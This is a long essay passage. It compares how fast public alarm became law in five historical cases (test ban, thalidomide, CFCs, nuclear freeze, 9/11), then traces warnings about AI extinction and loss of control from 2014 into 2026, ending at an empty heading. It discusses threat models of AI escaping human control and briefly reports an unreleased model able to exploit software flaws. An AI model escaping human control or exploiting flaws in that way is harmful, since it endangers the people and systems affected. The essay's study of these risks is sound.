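A veto point is a stage at which someone can stop a proposal that has majority support. An American bill has to get through committees, two chambers and the president, and may then face the courts. Opponents can stop it by winning at any one of these stages. A treaty adds the governments of other countries, each with its own veto points.

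Organised opponents know where these stages are. Gilens and Page's data include 1,357 proposals on which at least one interest group took a side. Most of the groups that did so opposed the change in 55 per cent of cases and supported it in 36 per cent. Salience also helps opponents if they care more about the issue than supporters do. A senator has little reason to worry about someone who supports background checks but votes on the economy, and a great deal of reason to worry about a gun owner who opposes them and votes on nothing else.

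Delay helps opponents too, because public attention fades. The economist Anthony Downs's *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972) divides the "issue-attention cycle" into five stages. At first only specialists and the people a problem hurts notice it. Then some event alarms the public, and people become enthusiastic about solving the problem quickly. In the third stage they realise what a solution would cost, and that some of them benefit from the arrangements that cause the problem. Interest then declines as people become discouraged, frightened or bored, and another issue takes its place. In the last stage the problem gets only occasional attention, although agencies and programmes set up during the period of enthusiasm may continue to work on it.

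Downs thought only some problems went through this cycle, most likely those that hurt a minority, came from arrangements benefiting many other people, and were no longer exciting to watch. Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, tested the idea on American government organisations and found that the organisations' activity peaked either during the period of greatest public concern or in the one just after it. Governments therefore respond to alarm, but much of their response comes while the alarm lasts, and any unfinished work has to compete with newer problems.

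This makes it important to have a proposal ready. The political scientist John Kingdon interviewed officials, lobbyists and researchers in Washington in the late 1970s for the book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), and concluded that problems, proposals and politics develop largely independently of one another. Problems come to officials' attention through disasters, statistics or complaints. Specialists work on proposals, often for years and often before anyone important has asked for them. Politics changes with elections and the national mood. A policy window opens when a pressing problem or a political change gives advocates a chance to push a proposal through, and it may close within weeks.

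A specialist who starts drafting a law only when politicians want one will probably finish after they have lost interest. Drafting a serious law means deciding who must do what, which agency will check, and what happens to people who refuse, and finding out which objections would defeat it. Advocates who did that work in quiet years can offer a minister a text while the minister still wants one. But they wrote the text for an earlier problem, so the resulting law may not fit the problem that caused the new alarm.

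### Five alarms that led to a law

**Fallout.** On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll. It was about two and a half times as powerful as its designers had predicted. Fallout drifted over more than 200 Marshall Islanders and the 23 crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon, whose radio operator died that September. More than 30 million people in Japan signed a petition against hydrogen bombs. American opinion turned against testing more slowly. In a 1957 Gallup poll, 63 per cent favoured stopping tests if all other countries did.

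The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union paused nuclear tests in November 1958, 56 months after Castle Bravo, while they negotiated. They had not agreed on any inspections, and the pause ended when the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961. The main obstacle to a treaty was underground tests, which are hard to tell from earthquakes at a distance. By early 1963 the Americans wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet territory and the Soviets would accept no more than three. The three governments avoided the dispute by leaving underground tests out of the treaty. The Americans and British had proposed a draft that did this in August 1962, so the final talks in Moscow took only ten days. The three governments signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty on 5 August 1963, and it entered into force on 10 October.

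Historians disagree about how much the public contributed to the treaty. Lawrence Wittner, a historian of the anti-nuclear movement, gives protesters much of the credit. Others point to the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, which frightened both leaders. American support for the treaty rose to about 80 per cent after President Kennedy campaigned for it, so the public was partly following the president, as Zaller's account of elite influence suggests.

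A West German company began selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1957, and women took it for morning sickness. It caused severe limb defects and other injuries in more than 10,000 babies around the world before the company withdrew it in November 1961. Few Americans had heard of it until 15 July 1962, when the Washington Post reported that Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, had kept it off the American market by repeatedly asking for better evidence that it was safe.

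Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings on the drug industry since 1959, mainly about high prices. In June 1962 his colleagues badly weakened his drug bill. After the Post's story, legislators who had been content to let the bill stall wanted a strong law. The Senate passed one unanimously in August, and Kennedy signed it on 10 October, 87 days after the story. Most of it took effect immediately, and some parts took effect in 1963.

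The law was based on an old draft, which can leave a law poorly matched to the problem that prompted it. Its most important new rule required companies to prove that a drug worked, but thalidomide's problem was that it was unsafe, and Kelsey had stopped it under the existing law. Kefauver's proposals on prices, the original purpose of the bill, did not survive.

The same alarm changed minds about abortion. Page and Shapiro cite reports of birth defects from thalidomide and rubella among the reasons more Americans came to accept legalising it. But Congress had no bill waiting, and many people firmly opposed legalisation. Colorado was one of the first states to relax its law, in 1967.

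**CFCs.** In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in the journal Nature that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) could destroy the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. Manufacturers used these gases in spray cans, refrigerators and foam. Nobody had yet observed any damage, and the warning rested on laboratory chemistry and calculation. American shoppers still responded by buying far fewer aerosol sprays. In March 1978, 45 months after the warning, federal agencies issued a ban on CFCs in most sprays.

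Then attention faded, much as Downs would have expected. Americans could see that the spray cans had changed, and regulators did little about the other uses of CFCs. DuPont, the largest producer, cut back its search for substitutes because it saw no market for them. By the mid-1980s world CFC production was back near its earlier peak.

In March 1985 governments agreed on a convention in Vienna that committed them to research and cooperation but set no limits on CFCs. Two months later, British scientists reported that more than a third of the ozone over their Antarctic station was disappearing each spring. DuPont announced its support for international limits in 1986. On 16 September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. It entered into force on 1 January 1989.

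The "ozone hole" gave the public a picture of the danger, but it is hard to judge how much it contributed to the agreement. Scientists had not yet established that CFCs caused the hole, and the negotiators tried to base the limits on the older theory. The convention and the negotiating group were also already in place.

**The nuclear freeze.** In 1980 Randall Forsberg, an American arms-control researcher, proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. On 12 June 1982 up to a million people marched in New York in support, and that autumn voters approved it in most of the states that held referendums on it. Polls regularly found that about 70 per cent of Americans agreed. The House of Representatives passed a non-binding resolution supporting a freeze in May 1983, but the Senate rejected one in October. In 1984 President Reagan, who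 opposed the freeze, won 49 of 50 states against a candidate who supported it. Evidently the freeze did not matter enough to its supporters to decide many votes.

Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, or INF Treaty, on 8 December 1987, and it entered into force on 1 June 1988. It abolished land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres but did not freeze or limit any other weapons. The United States had proposed abolishing the most important of these missiles in November 1981, and some officials liked the idea because they expected the Soviets to refuse. The Soviets did not accept until six years later, under Gorbachev.

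Of the five cases, this one is the weakest evidence for the power of public opinion. Wittner argues that protests in America and Europe pushed Reagan towards negotiation and encouraged Gorbachev. Reagan's admirers credit the new missiles that he deployed in Europe despite the protests. It is hard to see how the treaty could have happened without Gorbachev, and American voters had no part in choosing him.

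**11 September.** On 11 September 2001 hijackers killed nearly 3,000 people in the United States. The share of Americans who named terrorism as the country's most important problem rose from under 1 per cent before the attacks to 46 per cent in October. The Justice Department had a bill ready within about a week, partly because it could reuse earlier administrations' requests for surveillance powers, which Congress had refused. The Senate passed the final version of the Patriot Act by 98 votes to 1, and President Bush signed it on 26 October, 45 days after the attacks. Most of it took effect immediately.

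Public opinion had a clearer role here than in the other cases, though perhaps it allowed officials to act more than it pushed them to. Few voters had views on the details of wiretap law, but they wanted protection, and officials had their own list of what that required. Some members of Congress complained that they had not had time to read the bill.

### What made some responses fast

The table measures each delay from the event that set off wide public concern, because nobody can date a shift in opinion to the day. Choosing a different event can change the result a good deal. For thalidomide, the American law took three months by the table's measure, but more than ten months counting from the drug's withdrawal in West Germany.

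| Alarm | Clock starts | Signed | In force | Months to signing | Months to entry into force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fallout | 1 March 1954 | 5 August 1963 | 10 October 1963 | 113 | 115 |
| Thalidomide | 15 July 1962 | 10 October 1962 | Mostly at once | 3 | 3 |
| CFCs | 28 June 1974 | 16 September 1987 | 1 January 1989 | 159 | 174 |
| Nuclear freeze | 12 June 1982 | 8 December 1987 | 1 June 1988 | 66 | 72 |
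| 11 September | 11 September 2001 | 26 October 2001 | Mostly at once | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The two fast responses were domestic laws and the three slow ones were treaties. With only five cases, it is very hard to separate the effect of needing other countries' consent from the effects of other differences, though the details of each case help a little.

Visible harm mattered in both fast cases. Newspapers printed photographs of the injured children, and millions of people watched the towers fall on television. But the crew of the Lucky Dragon were visible victims too, and the test ban took more than nine years. Visible harm may be enough to make people want action without making it easier for them to agree on what to do.

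Acting quickly also seems to require a ready draft, though a draft alone does not seem to be enough. Congress could act within weeks in 1962 and 2001 because somebody had already written most of the text. The proposal behind the INF Treaty existed early too, but it had no effect until the other side wanted it.

The number of people who had to agree seems to have mattered most. Kennedy and Bush each needed one legislature, and hardly anyone in it wanted to be seen voting no. The test ban needed agreement between rival governments that did not trust each other, and it took years largely because they could not agree on how to check for cheating. The American ban on CFC sprays came nearly ten years before the international agreement, which gives a rough comparison within a single case.

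Substitutes made restrictions easier to accept. Companies could fill spray cans with other gases or sell pumps, and the nuclear powers could go on testing underground, which made the test ban tolerable to their armed forces. The history of CFCs also suggests that policy helps create substitutes. DuPont slowed its research on them when it expected no regulation, and resumed it when regulation looked likely.

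The fast responses all came too late to prevent the harm that prompted them. In 1999 an American commission on national security warned that attacks would probably kill Americans on their own soil, possibly in large numbers, but Congress passed nothing like the Patriot Act at the time. The CFC case is more encouraging because governments limited the gases before the worst damage occurred, but they had about 13 years to do it.

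### From a law to its effect

For AI, the response lag that matters is the time from a shift in opinion to a measure that works in practice. A law or treaty can be signed, and even enter into force, well before then.

The drug law of 1962 passed quickly, but its full effect came slowly. New drugs had to meet the higher standard almost immediately, but thousands of products already on sale also had to be reviewed. In 1966 the Food and Drug Administration asked the National Academy of Sciences to start reviewing them. By 1984 the agency had finished with more than 3,000 products and found over 1,000 of them ineffective. Some Americans therefore kept buying medicines that did not work for up to two decades after Congress required proof of effectiveness.

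The Montreal Protocol at first required only a 50 percent cut in CFCs, which would not have saved the ozone layer. Governments agreed in 1990 to phase CFCs out completely, and in 1992 they moved the deadline forward. CFCs stay in the atmosphere for decades, and a 2022 United Nations scientific assessment projected that ozone over Antarctica would return to its 1980 level around 2066. That would be 92 years after Molina and Rowland's warning, although the protocol has prevented a great deal of damage.

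Arms agreements took effect faster where the signatories could comply by stopping an activity or destroying weapons they already had. Fallout from American, British and Soviet tests dropped sharply after the three countries signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty in 1963. France and China did not sign and kept testing in the atmosphere, France until 1974 and China until 1980. The treaty also didn't slow the arms race much, since the United States and the Soviet Union conducted more tests after it than before, nearly all underground. The two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles within three years under the INF Treaty, with inspectors watching. The United States withdrew from that treaty in 2019, after accusing Russia of breaking it.

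A law can also take effect quickly and achieve little. Congress passed the Patriot Act in 45 days, and the government later used one section of it to collect Americans' telephone records in bulk. In 2014 an official oversight board reported that it had found no case in which this programme made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation involving a threat to the country. The 45 days should not be read as the time the government took to make people safer.

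### The alarms that did not lead to a law

These five cases are in the table because a law or treaty followed each alarm. This makes the usual lag look shorter than it is, because it leaves out the longest waits, which are for alarms that have not yet produced a law.

Climate change is an obvious omission. In June 1988 the NASA scientist James Hansen told a Senate committee that global warming had begun, and newspapers put his testimony on their front pages. Congress has since subsidised clean energy, but it has never passed a law capping the country's greenhouse gas emissions. By December 2026, more than 450 months had passed since the testimony, with no sign of such a law. The background-check bill that failed in 2013 would be another case. Congress did pass a gun law in June 2022, a month after a massacre at a school in Uvalde, Texas, but it extended checks mainly for buyers under 21.

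Gilens and Page's data avoid much of this problem, because they start from what the public wanted and include the proposals that failed. They don't measure the response to a sudden alarm, and people favoured many of the proposals without much urgency. Even so, when four-fifths of the public wanted a change, more than half the time it didn't happen within four years.

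## AI risk from 2014 to 2025: private worry, public warnings and little law

Alarm about AI is more recent than alarm about climate change, but by the end of 2025 well-known scientists had been warning for more than eleven years that people might lose control of AI. Few laws had followed. Part of the reason could be that researchers and officials were more worried than they let on. There is some evidence that they were, though much of it comes from campaigners.

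### Early warnings and what they cost

In 2013 David Krueger began a master's degree at the University of Montreal, then one of the few centres of deep learning, the method behind today's AI. He already feared that AI might cause human extinction. In his memoir, *Diary of a doomer*, he writes that he expected the experts either had good reasons not to worry, looked forward to AI replacing humanity, or had never thought about it, and he found that mostly they hadn't thought about it. When a labmate asked over drinks what would happen after superhuman AI, Krueger said it would probably "eat the earth", and everyone looked at him as if he were crazy.

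The first prominent warnings came in 2014. The physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote in *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*, an article in The Independent, that creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and might be the last. The writers asked whether we would just tell aliens to call when they got here if they sent word that they would arrive in a few decades. That summer the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a dense book that became a surprise bestseller, and in October Elon Musk said that with AI "we are summoning the demon".

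Deep learning researchers were mostly annoyed. Russell had co-written the field's main textbook, but Krueger's colleagues dismissed him as a representative of old-fashioned AI. Yoshua Bengio, one of Krueger's supervisors and now a leading campaigner on the danger, said people read too much science fiction. Bengio sent the lab's mailing list a radio interview in which he played down the danger. Krueger answered that he agreed more with the alarmists, and the argument ran to 66 replies. Andrew Ng, another prominent researcher, compared concern about AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

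A milder message drew much more support. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangers from technology, brought together about 80 researchers, executives and other experts in Puerto Rico. According to the institute's *2015 a year in review*, relatively few AI researchers had been thinking about safety before the meeting, but by the end essentially everyone there had signed an open letter. *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), from CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies extinction risks, lists all three founders of the AI company DeepMind among the signatories. Nearly 7,000 people had signed by the time a journal printed the text as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015).

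The letter asked for research to make AI "robust and beneficial", which people could support without holding any view about extinction. Krueger complained at the time that the research agenda published with it lacked urgency, and guessed that this was a deliberate attempt to win wider support. Even so, the president of a Washington think tank called such concerns "Luddite-induced paranoia". In *Think-tank dismisses leading AI researchers as luddites*, Russell and Tegmark (2015) found this charge bizarre.

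By 2016 the mockery had largely given way to politeness. In the second part of *Diary of a doomer*, Krueger describes telling strangers at conferences that he was trying to stop AI from killing everyone. They would say that was cool and start describing their own work on topics such as computer vision. He felt they were treating him like a member of a cult.

Krueger wrote this about a decade later and takes a side in the argument, though he reproduces one of his emails from the time. His account is good evidence that people who raised the subject suffered for it. But it also counts against the idea that many people were hiding their worry, since most of his colleagues apparently had no considered view to hide.

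### The fire alarm that may never ring

Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2017 essay *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence* offered an explanation for this calm. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that can do roughly whatever a person can. Yudkowsky was answering people who thought it was too early to work on the danger and assumed some later event would make it clear to everyone when to begin.

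The essay starts from an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. Students filled in a questionnaire while smoke seeped into the room. Of those who were alone, 75 per cent responded. If students in groups of three had each been as likely to respond as a student alone, someone would have responded in about 98 per cent of groups (1 − 0.25³). But in five of the eight groups of three, nobody responded, even when the smoke made them cough. When a student sat with two actors who pretended not to care, only 10 per cent responded.

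Yudkowsky read this as pluralistic ignorance among students who were afraid of looking panicky. A fire alarm gets people to leave because everyone has heard it and knows that everyone else has, so nobody will look foolish for going. It works even though most alarms are false and smoke under a door is better evidence of a fire. The students' hesitation therefore came from fear of embarrassment, though they probably experienced it as doubt about whether there was a fire.

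Yudkowsky then argued that only AGI itself would do this for AI, because people can explain away every earlier sign. When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, some people concluded that AI had advanced, but they mostly learned that chess needs less intelligence than they had thought. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which won at the board game Go in 2016, worried Yudkowsky more because its methods were more general. But anyone who wanted to dismiss this could say that Go had turned out to be easy too.

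Experts can't be relied on to warn us in time either. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90 per cent confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he oversaw one. People who knew less would have been even more surprised. AI researchers also tend to judge how far away AGI is by how hard their work feels. Work at the frontier always feels hard, so AGI can seem distant to them even when it is close.

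Yudkowsky once heard most of a panel of famous researchers agree that AGI was very far off. He then asked the panel to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them gave tentative answers. He concluded that their confidence about the distant future did not come from any worked-out model of progress.

The essay also contains a test for anyone who feels too unsure to act. Someone who thinks there is an even chance of AGI within some number of years imagines that everyone else agrees, both on those odds and on what to do. If acting then feels much easier, they were hesitating because of other people rather than uncertainty about the date.

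Grace (2021), who runs the research project AI Impacts, agreed that embarrassment suppresses caution but doubted that alarms work this way or that people need one. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people sitting with actors stayed in the room even though a fire alarm was ringing. People who do leave may be escaping unbearable noise or avoiding trouble with their university or employer.

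Grace also pointed out that people often escape danger without an alarm. One person asks whether anyone can smell something, another thinks it might be smoke, and a third gets up to look. She thought concern about the ozone layer and early genetic engineering had grown in roughly this way. Hawking's statement that AI was a problem worked more like a fire alarm than AlphaGo's technical breakthrough did, because a respected person had taken responsibility for the judgement.

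The two accounts are more alike than they look. In Grace's, someone in the crowd is always ready to speak next, while in Yudkowsky's there is a gap in the thresholds at which people will speak. Grace has been mostly right that people would speak up without a single decisive event, and Yudkowsky was right that the signs would stay open to dispute. He predicted, for example, that sceptics would point to the lack of an AI that could hold a sensible conversation. ChatGPT could do that by the end of 2022, and experts still did not agree. Neither account shows that a gradual build-up of concern would be fast enough, and Grace conceded that it did not look "obviously up to the challenge".

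### The warnings of 2023

In February 2023 Microsoft released a chatbot, Bing Chat, that insulted and threatened some of its users. *AI scares and changing public beliefs*, a post on the forum LessWrong that spring, welcomed the resulting scare and looked forward to the next one. Its writer noted that two sceptics, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the podcast host Russ Roberts, had become more concerned, and expected further scares to make more experts concerned, whose views would then reach the public.

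The writer found it easy to persuade laypeople and very hard to persuade experts. A close friend who had worked at DeepMind accepted that the danger might be real, but thought that AGI was about 30 years off, if it came at all, and that the people worrying about it seemed like a cult. The writer also feared a repeat of the climate debate, in which half the American public became more sceptical as the scientific evidence grew stronger. AI was not yet a party issue, and the writer wanted people who understood the danger to learn to explain it respectfully, without overstating their certainty, before it became one.

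Some experts had already begun to speak out. On 22 March the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Thousands of people, including Bengio and Musk, signed it, but no leading laboratory paused. *To Fear AI, or Not, That Is the Question*, an article in Bloomberg Businessweek, contrasted the letter's talk of an "out-of-control race" with the friendly mood in Puerto Rico eight years earlier.

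About a week after the letter, a reporter asked the White House press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, about the claim that AI would kill everyone on Earth. Krueger (2023) recounted in *Facing AI Extinction* that Jean-Pierre couldn't suppress her laughter.

On 1 May 2023 the New York Times reported that Geoffrey Hinton, who had done as much as anyone to make deep learning work, had left Google. He said he had left so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected the company. He also said that he had only recently changed his mind, having long thought that AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more. Bengio changed his mind in the same period. The two most important converts of that year therefore seem mainly to have responded to new evidence, ChatGPT and GPT-4, rather than to have revealed worries they had long hidden. Working for Google had probably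 delayed Hinton's warning, though.

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that Krueger had proposed. It begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and names pandemics and nuclear war as comparable risks. Hinton and Bengio signed, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. When a reporter asked about it at the White House, nobody laughed this time, according to *AI #14*, an issue of Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter.

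The laughter and the silence were only two months apart. AI had not changed much in that time, but more people had become willing to put their names to their fear. This is one small episode, but it fits Grace's idea that a respected person's word can serve as an alarm. Signing the sentence also required very little, because it named no law or limit, and a company could sign it and go on building.

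Officials were at least curious. Orpheus and hath's *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk* describes 50 to 70 meetings that an AI safety researcher held with congressional staff that May and June. On 30 October President Biden ordered companies to tell the government about their most powerful models and the results of safety tests. Two days later 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union met at Bletchley Park in England and signed a declaration that AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The declaration was not binding, but Britain and the United States each set up an institute to test advanced models.

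### The retreat of 2024

The mood in Washington changed quickly. In January 2023 Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman with a computer science degree, wrote that AI freaked him out. By the spring of 2024 he co-chaired the House task force on AI and told POLITICO that he would need to know exactly what harm a law would prevent. The POLITICO article, *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand*, also quotes his Republican co-chair, Jay Obernolte, as saying that more lawmakers were openly questioning whether advanced models were so dangerous. Obernolte had been talking for months with IBM and its allies. The doubters may have been convinced by new arguments, or they may have had doubts all along and felt free to express them once others did.

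In May 2024 Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI, where they had led a team working on how to control superhuman AI. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Sutskever said he was confident that OpenAI would build AGI safely, and a month later founded a competitor devoted to safe superintelligence.

The news site Vox then reported that OpenAI had been asking departing staff to promise never to criticise it, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. For some, those shares were most of their wealth. Sam Altman, the chief executive, apologised, and the company dropped the terms. In June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter asking for the right to warn the public about risks. Six of them withheld their names.

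This is probably the most direct evidence of hidden worry from before 2026. The agreements penalized people for speaking out, and the anonymous signatories held a view they were unwilling to voice under their own names. But six people are a tiny fraction of the staff of two large companies, and we can't tell from the letter how many others agreed with them.

That year's main attempt at a law was SB 1047, a California bill that state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February. In its final form, it applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan and be able to shut a model down, and the state could have sued them if their failures led to mass deaths or at least $500 million of damage. More than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies publicly supported the bill. OpenAI, Meta and several members of Congress,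 including former Speaker Nancy Pelosi, opposed it. The legislature passed it in August, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, arguing that it singled out the largest models and could give people a false sense of security.

Supporters of the bill drew opposite lessons from its veto. Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes the dispute in the institute's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*. He had advised the drafters to be much more explicit about extinction. A friend of his who helped write the bill thought that it had been slightly too controversial and that a weaker version might have passed. Soares thought that politicians had taken it for an attempt by big companies to shut out small ones, because people who really expected everyone to die would not ask for annual reports. He admitted that the veto was consistent with both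 explanations.

Opponents of AI safety expected a preference cascade in their favour. Soon after Donald Trump won the presidential election in November 2024, From the New World's *Progressive “Groups”, AI, and Diminishing Returns* announced that "the preference cascade is coming for 'AI Safety'". It said that opinion on Covid lockdowns and diversity programmes had reversed within weeks, and that people had then pretended they had always held their new views. In its view, this had begun with AI too. Bloomberg had reported that leading companies were gaining less than they had hoped from making their models larger, and it claimed that many who feared AI were suddenly calling this obvious.

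This forecast was wrong about technology. In December OpenAI announced o3, which was far better at mathematics and programming than earlier models, and AI kept improving fast. The forecast was more accurate about politics for a while. Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day in office, and talk of safety became unpopular in Washington. But most of that change came from an election that replaced the people in charge. A preference cascade requires the same people to start saying something different, and apart from Obernolte's remark there is little evidence that many did.

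The term "preference cascade" appeals to people in a political minority because it implies that the majority secretly agrees with them. People on both sides of the AI argument have now used it this way, and they can't both be right. Earlier surveys or private testimony could support either claim, but the newsletter included no such evidence.

### Warnings and law in 2025

In February 2025 governments met again, this time in Paris, at a summit whose name France had changed from "safety" to "action". The American vice-president, JD Vance, said that the future of AI would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". The United States and Britain both declined to sign the closing declaration. Within days, Peter Kyle, the British technology secretary, told a security conference in Munich that losing control of advanced AI would be catastrophic. A minister could evidently still give such a warning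 in public, but his government had no bill to address the danger.

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. Governors and state legislators of both parties objected, as did campaigners for children's safety and for musicians. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove that provision. The senators were defending the powers of the states and laws such as those on deepfakes, so the vote is weak evidence of whether they feared extinction. In December Trump signed an order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

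California tried again with SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, a year to the day after his veto. Large developers must publish their plans for avoiding catastrophes, report serious safety incidents to the state and protect employees who raise concerns. The law does not require them to be able to shut a model down, and the maximum fine is $1 million per violation. Wiener introduced this bill too, early in 2025. He added its transparency requirements in July, after a panel that Newsom had appointed recommended more openness from the companies.

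The European Union went further with its AI Act, which since August 2025 has obliged companies to assess and reduce the serious risks of their most capable models. But the European Commission had proposed the act in 2021, mainly to regulate uses such as hiring and policing. It also could not fine the makers of these models until August 2026.

The warnings had meanwhile become blunter. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Soares, came out on 16 September and became a bestseller. On 22 October the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. Hinton and Bengio signed, along with Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind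 and Anthropic, whose companies were trying to build superintelligence, did not sign, although all three had signed the 2023 sentence that called reducing the risk of extinction a priority.

### Was the worry there all along?

The best evidence about experts' views comes from the surveys of machine learning researchers that AI Impacts has run since 2016. The median respondent put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, at 5 per cent in 2016, 2022 and 2023. In the 2023 survey, which had 2,778 respondents, between 38 and 51 per cent of researchers, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

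Researchers' public statements about AI risk changed greatly between 2016 and 2023, while their survey answers barely changed, as we would expect if they were revealing a view they already held.

But respondents may not have thought very hard about their answers. In 2016 the surveyors asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and the combined forecast was an even chance within 44 years. They asked others when machines could do every occupation, which sounds like nearly the same question, and the forecast was an even chance within 121 years. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay suggested that the second group was trying to be consistent with the dates it had just given for automating several individual jobs. Since a change of wording and context moved the answer by 77 years, a steady 5 per cent may mean little more than that respondents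 thought the outcome unlikely but weren't sure. Most of the researchers contacted also didn't reply. The surveys are fairly good evidence that dismissing the danger outright was never the consensus it appeared to be, but weaker evidence that researchers were frightened and hiding it.

The evidence about politicians' private views is weaker, because it comes only from people who tried to persuade them. Soares describes a dinner where he had urged the other guests to speak their minds to an elected official. The boldest guest suggested that AI might help Iran with nuclear material. The official replied that they had much bigger worries, including superintelligence wiping people out, perhaps starting within three years. Soares also said that members of Congress had praised his book privately but that none would yet endorse it in public.

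If these stories are accurate, some officials were hiding real fear, and so were the guests at the dinner. But MIRI published the stories to promote the book, Soares could not name the officials, and he mentions that some people think officials tell supporters what they want to hear. Guests at a dinner with campaigners are not speaking anonymously, so their remarks may not reflect what they believe. Similarly, a politician who praises a book but declines to be quoted may be afraid of voters or may just be polite to its author.

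The campaign group ControlAI has more systematic evidence, from Britain. García Martínez (2025) reports in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that about one in three of the parliamentarians she and her colleagues briefed agreed to support a public statement that mentions extinction. Because politicians are polite, she gave more weight to actions like this than to compliments. Her sequel, *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, reports that staffers and MPs had warned at the start that nobody would sign a statement containing that word. By February 2026, more than 100 parliamentarians had done so.

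The warnings suggest that people misjudged their peers, and the campaign seems to have grown as a threshold model predicts. The first ten supporters were the hardest to win, and the next few dozen came at a steady rate. After 40 or 50, supporters began introducing colleagues, and each new signature took less work. At a rate of one supporter for every three briefings, her 126 briefings of parliamentarians would have produced about 42 supporters, so well over half of the total must have come at a higher rate or by another route. One other route was pressure from voters. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, an evaluation on the Effective Altruism Forum, says the group's British subscribers sent more than 10,000 emails.

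One hundred supporters are only about 6 per cent of the members of Britain's national and devolved parliaments, and those who agreed to a briefing were probably more interested than the rest. The statement is also fairly easy to sign, because it reports that scientists and company heads have called reducing the risk of extinction a priority, and signatories do not have to predict extinction themselves.

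García Martínez found that 80 to 85 per cent of the parliamentarians she met in the first months were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from using tools like ChatGPT for small tasks. One staffer thought it was good only for chicken recipes, "and not even very good ones". One parliamentarian assumed that a company's board would stop any system that was too dangerous. Most of these people hadn't given AI much thought until someone briefed them, so they do not seem to have been hiding a fear of it.

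## 2026: researchers, executives and politicians speak openly

Most of the British parliamentarians had hardly thought about AI, so they had no fear of it to hide. People at AI companies were more likely to be hiding one, because they think about AI every day. In 2026 many of them said publicly that AI was advancing too fast, and some said it might kill everyone.

### January to June

In January Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, shared a panel at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Hassabis said a somewhat slower pace would be better for society but would need coordination. Amodei expected powerful AI sooner than Hassabis did, but said he would prefer Hassabis's timetable. A few days later Amodei published a 38-page essay on the dangers of AI. Axios' *Anthropic's warning to the world* (2026) quoted his warning of a "real danger" that superhuman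 AI would do civilisation-level damage unless people intervened quickly and intelligently.

When Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team in February, he wrote in a letter that "the world is in peril". He blamed a series of connected crises, not just AI, and few people outside the field noticed the letter.

In April Anthropic disclosed that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos, could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. On 4 June Anthropic became the first leading laboratory to call explicitly for a way to pause AI development worldwide, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The company said that Claude now wrote more than 80 per cent of its code. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, also from June, Amodei compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking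 tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to say hello to another tree.

By midsummer, the minority of people who followed AI closely knew that the head of a leading company feared a catastrophe and that his company wanted the world to be able to slow or stop AI development.

### The Hugging Face breach and the July letter

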